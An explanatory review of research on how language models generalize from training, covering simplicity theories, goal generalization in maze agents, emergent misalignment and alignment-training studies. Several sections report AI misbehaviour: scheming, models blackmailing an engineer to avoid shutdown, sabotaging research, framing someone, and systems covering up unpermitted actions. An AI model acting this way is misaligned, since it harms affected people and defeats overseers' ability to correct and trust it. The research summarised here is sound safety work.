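Researchers disagree about whether this gap can be closed. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, posted on an online forum, is about which policy a language model learns by default when several would achieve a similar training loss. It proposes measuring such tendencies directly, by training a model on a narrow signal and then testing it for a broader trait.

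One commenter replied that research on inductive bias seemed to work at "a much lower level of abstraction" than ideas like scheming, in which a model hides harmful aims behind cooperative behavior. The commenter asked whether the author was using inductive bias as a metaphor or believed scheming could be expressed in low-level terms. The author agreed that the levels differ and avoids the term for that reason.

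But the author also expects low-level research to help. Work on how networks lose the ability to learn new things might explain when a policy resists further training. A network may also learn a policy more easily if it already contains circuitry that the policy can reuse. The author thinks a theory of high-level tendencies must be consistent with theories of simpler phenomena and add to them.

A complete low-level account of how gradient descent changes a network's parameters would in principle cover scheming too, because parameters are all that gradient descent changes. But that account wouldn't tell us which of the resulting functions count as scheming. To make it useful, researchers have to find a quantity they can measure before training that predicts a specific behavior, such as scheming, afterward. Two theoretical arguments use general notions of simplicity for this purpose.

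### A simpler solution than the intended one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training could favor a simple, misaligned solution even if the data fully specify the intended behavior. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. The theory spreads probability over all parameter settings and calculates which regions hold most of it after n training examples, rather than tracking gradient descent.

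A region's probability depends on how well its best setting fits the data and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. After n examples, a setting becomes implausible if its average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. Suppose the excess loss is w², where w is the difference between one parameter and its best value. After 10,000 examples, w can plausibly lie between −0.01 and 0.01. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the plausible range is ten times as wide, from −0.1 to 0.1.

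In general, the plausible volume shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. A low coefficient means a broad, flat region, and the theory treats the solution there as simple. Leaving out smaller terms, the negative logarithm of a region's probability is

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

up to a constant that is the same for every region, where ℓ is the average loss at the region's best setting. A simple solution is therefore more probable than a more accurate intended one as long as

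n / log n < (λ_intended − λ_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_intended).

Suppose the coefficients differ by 100 and the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 per example. The simple solution is then more probable up to about 1.4 million examples. If its loss is higher by only 0.0001, it stays more probable up to about 17 million. If both solutions fit the data equally well, more examples of the same kind only make the simple one more probable.

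This formula could produce real forecasts if it used measured values. Researchers can estimate a solution's coefficient once they have the solution, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give no values for an aligned language model and a misaligned rival. They argue that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that complies on most training inputs may use fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if it is true.

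It is also uncertain how well a Bayesian theory describes gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) with transformers that had to infer linear rules from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a solution with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient, as the theory suggests if training steps play the role of examples. But the earlier, simpler solution generalized, while the later, more complex one memorized the training rules.

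Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use spectral theory only as an example in this argument. They mention that kernel methods learn patterns with large eigenvalues faster, to illustrate how some patterns in data go "deeper" than others. The formula contains no eigenvalues or frequencies.

### A bias toward short programs

Singular learning theory measures simplicity by the shape of the loss around a solution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) measures it by the length of a computer program. The paper starts from the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no learner can do better than chance on all possible problems.

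In their example, an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each possible value at 0 occurs in the same number of them. For example, f(x) = x gives 0 at x = 0, while f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, gives 9. Experience with earlier problems can't justify preferring the first function, because generalizing from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem.

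Universal approximation theorems don't explain how networks generalize either. Ebtekar and colleagues call it misleading to explain the success of neural networks by their ability to approximate any function, since histograms have the same ability. A histogram with narrow enough bars can closely match any continuous function on a bounded region, but it gives no prediction for inputs that fall in a bar with no data.

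They propose a preference for short programs, known as Solomonoff induction. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L). The average therefore gives the observed data at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the program does. The average's total loss, measured in bits as in the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues, is then at most L bits higher than the program's. For a program of 1,000 bits, the extra loss is at most 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

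The length of a program depends on what information the computer already has. For example, someone who owns a copy of Hamlet needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to identify the play. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure program length relative to all the information available to the learner, including data stored elsewhere that a short command can retrieve. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

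Whether aligned behavior is complex depends on what a model has already learned. A program that specified an honest adviser's behavior from scratch would be enormous. A model trained on millions of descriptions of honest advisers might need only a little more information to specify that behavior. But it has also been trained on descriptions of liars, and nobody has calculated which behavior would take less additional information to specify.

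The bound is also weaker for questions of safety than it may seem, because it limits the total loss rather than the loss on each prediction. Giving the right action a probability of one in a million adds only about 20 bits to the loss, so a bound of 1,000 bits permits 50 such mistakes. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees each correct answer before making its next prediction, which a deployed model often doesn't.

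Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so the argument also needs evidence that real networks resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large part of the parameter space corresponds to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They say it is not yet known whether this bias extends to short programs in general or what it implies for practical training methods.

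### Forecasting goals from training history

The most successful forecast of goals so far comes from experiments in a small artificial world. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards instead of correct answers. Each agent was a convolutional network that took an image of the maze as input. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step.

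Some of Brown and Young's 298 agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross. Others trained on one goal for three million steps and then on another for three million more. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each pair, they placed the agent in mazes containing both objects and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 attempts.

Nothing in training determined these choices, but the agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

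They then tried to predict the choices from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. The table shows a simplified version in which that level is 2 and all feature values start at zero and change at the same rate.

| Feature | After training on red crosses | After further training on red diamonds | After training only on red diamonds |
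|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, a red diamond already has a value of 1 because it is red. Red and diamond share the one remaining unit equally. Crosses keep their old value, red gains value, and diamonds gain less than they would have on their own. All three effects appeared in the real agents. In this example, an agent that reaches one of the two objects would choose a green cross over a green diamond about 62% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only diamonds.

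The full model also lets features differ in how fast they gain value and training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers for these effects, shared by all the agents. Even when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tested. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so order mattered less than one might expect from the example.

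Brown and Young don't use spectral or approximation theory, but their model has a similar structure. In their simplified model, training on one object changes the value of another in proportion to a measure of the objects' similarity, which is the model's neural tangent kernel. They fitted this measure to the behavior of earlier agents rather than calculating it from the network. They also knew the relevant features in advance because they built a world where objects differ only in color and shape. Each agent had a single random seed, and none was a language model.

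### Predicting which values change together

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar forecast for language models in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave. They trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 49 of these values separately, using two training methods, and measured how training on each value affected the other 65.

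To do this, they treated a value as a rule that picks one of two actions in a described situation, and wrote 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. This provides a set of inputs and a target, two of the theorems' requirements. A model that follows a value in 60% of the relevant situations before training and 80% afterward has closed half of the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. A fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

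Before this training, Liu and colleagues represented each value in several ways and calculated how similar the values were under each one. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best methods used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed responses that support or oppose a value, and they reached a correlation of 0.45.

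A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture effects that are stronger in one direction. For example, training on kindness might affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. This limitation explains little of the shortfall, because a perfect symmetric measure would have reached 0.89. The forecast is useful for deciding which side effects to check first, but not for ruling any out.

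Liu and colleagues also used activations to predict how firmly a model would hold to a combination of values. They trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values, then added a response to the conversation that violated those values and tested whether the model went back to following them. Models were more robust when the values in their set had more similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values didn't predict robustness reliably.

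One of Liu and colleagues' methods compares the directions in which training on each value would push the activations. This resembles the neural tangent kernel, which compares the effects of training through the parameters. However, they don't calculate eigenfunctions, frequencies or approximation rates, and they chose among their methods by testing them.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside it. Betley, Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code could become broadly misaligned when they answered open-ended questions about power, harm or society. This is called emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes, so they hadn't simply lost their safeguards.

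The same paper describes later work that produced the effect in three families of models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Even a very small change to the parameters, restricted to a single direction in one weight matrix, was enough to produce it. The original finding did not confirm an earlier prediction, and Liu and colleagues list it among examples of unexpected generalization.

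A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied how to obtain this narrow solution by adding a penalty to the loss for moving the model's output probabilities away from a reference. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and tends to change the model's behavior more broadly.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for better solutions by changing the learning schedule. None of their strong runs was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but the search covered one narrow fine-tuning task, so it doesn't show that better solutions are rare.

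One explanation is a preference for short descriptions. "Behave badly" is shorter than "behave badly when writing code, and well otherwise", at least for a model that already represents bad behavior as a single concept. But this explanation came after the result. If the models had behaved badly only when writing code, one could have explained that by the same preference, saying that changing one habit is simpler than changing a whole character.

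Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. These findings help explain how the effect spreads and provide a way to forecast which questions will show it, using patterns in the activations rather than the frequencies of a target function.

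### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Broad generalization can also help developers. In a 2025 study of fictional ethical dilemmas, Claude and other models sometimes chose harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

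| Additional training data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself faces the dilemma and can act on it with software tools. The advice data were therefore much less like the tests, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that covered similar dilemmas.

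Similarity between training and test situations was clearly a poor predictor of the results here, and the quality of the answers seems to have mattered more. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

Kutasov and colleagues call the success of the advice data surprising, so they hadn't forecast it. That success led them to expect that documents about the constitution would help too. Combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers correctly predicted the direction of the change, but they didn't calculate its size in advance or use spectral or approximation theory.

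Where safety training has gaps, a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fallback resembles the constant prediction that image networks revert to, but it depends on the prompt and can be an elaborate plan, so the theorem about constant predictions doesn't cover it.

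In the same experiments, training on dilemmas like those in the tests failed to generalize. It improved the test scores but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this training.

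Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less hopeful about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

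This is consistent with the success of the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and some carried over to very different situations while others didn't. Lindsey is describing how such attempts often turn out. A developer with a new dataset will find it hard to tell in advance which result to expect, and Lindsey gives the need to anticipate how training will shape alignment as one reason his team changed its priorities.

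Developers can instead try many methods and keep those that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The agents proposed training methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time, and used its scores on safety tests to guide the next attempt. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

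This kind of search doesn't require a theory of generalization, but it can select only for what the tests measure. Anthropic cautions that the simulated conversations are only a proxy for misalignment in real use, and that the study didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
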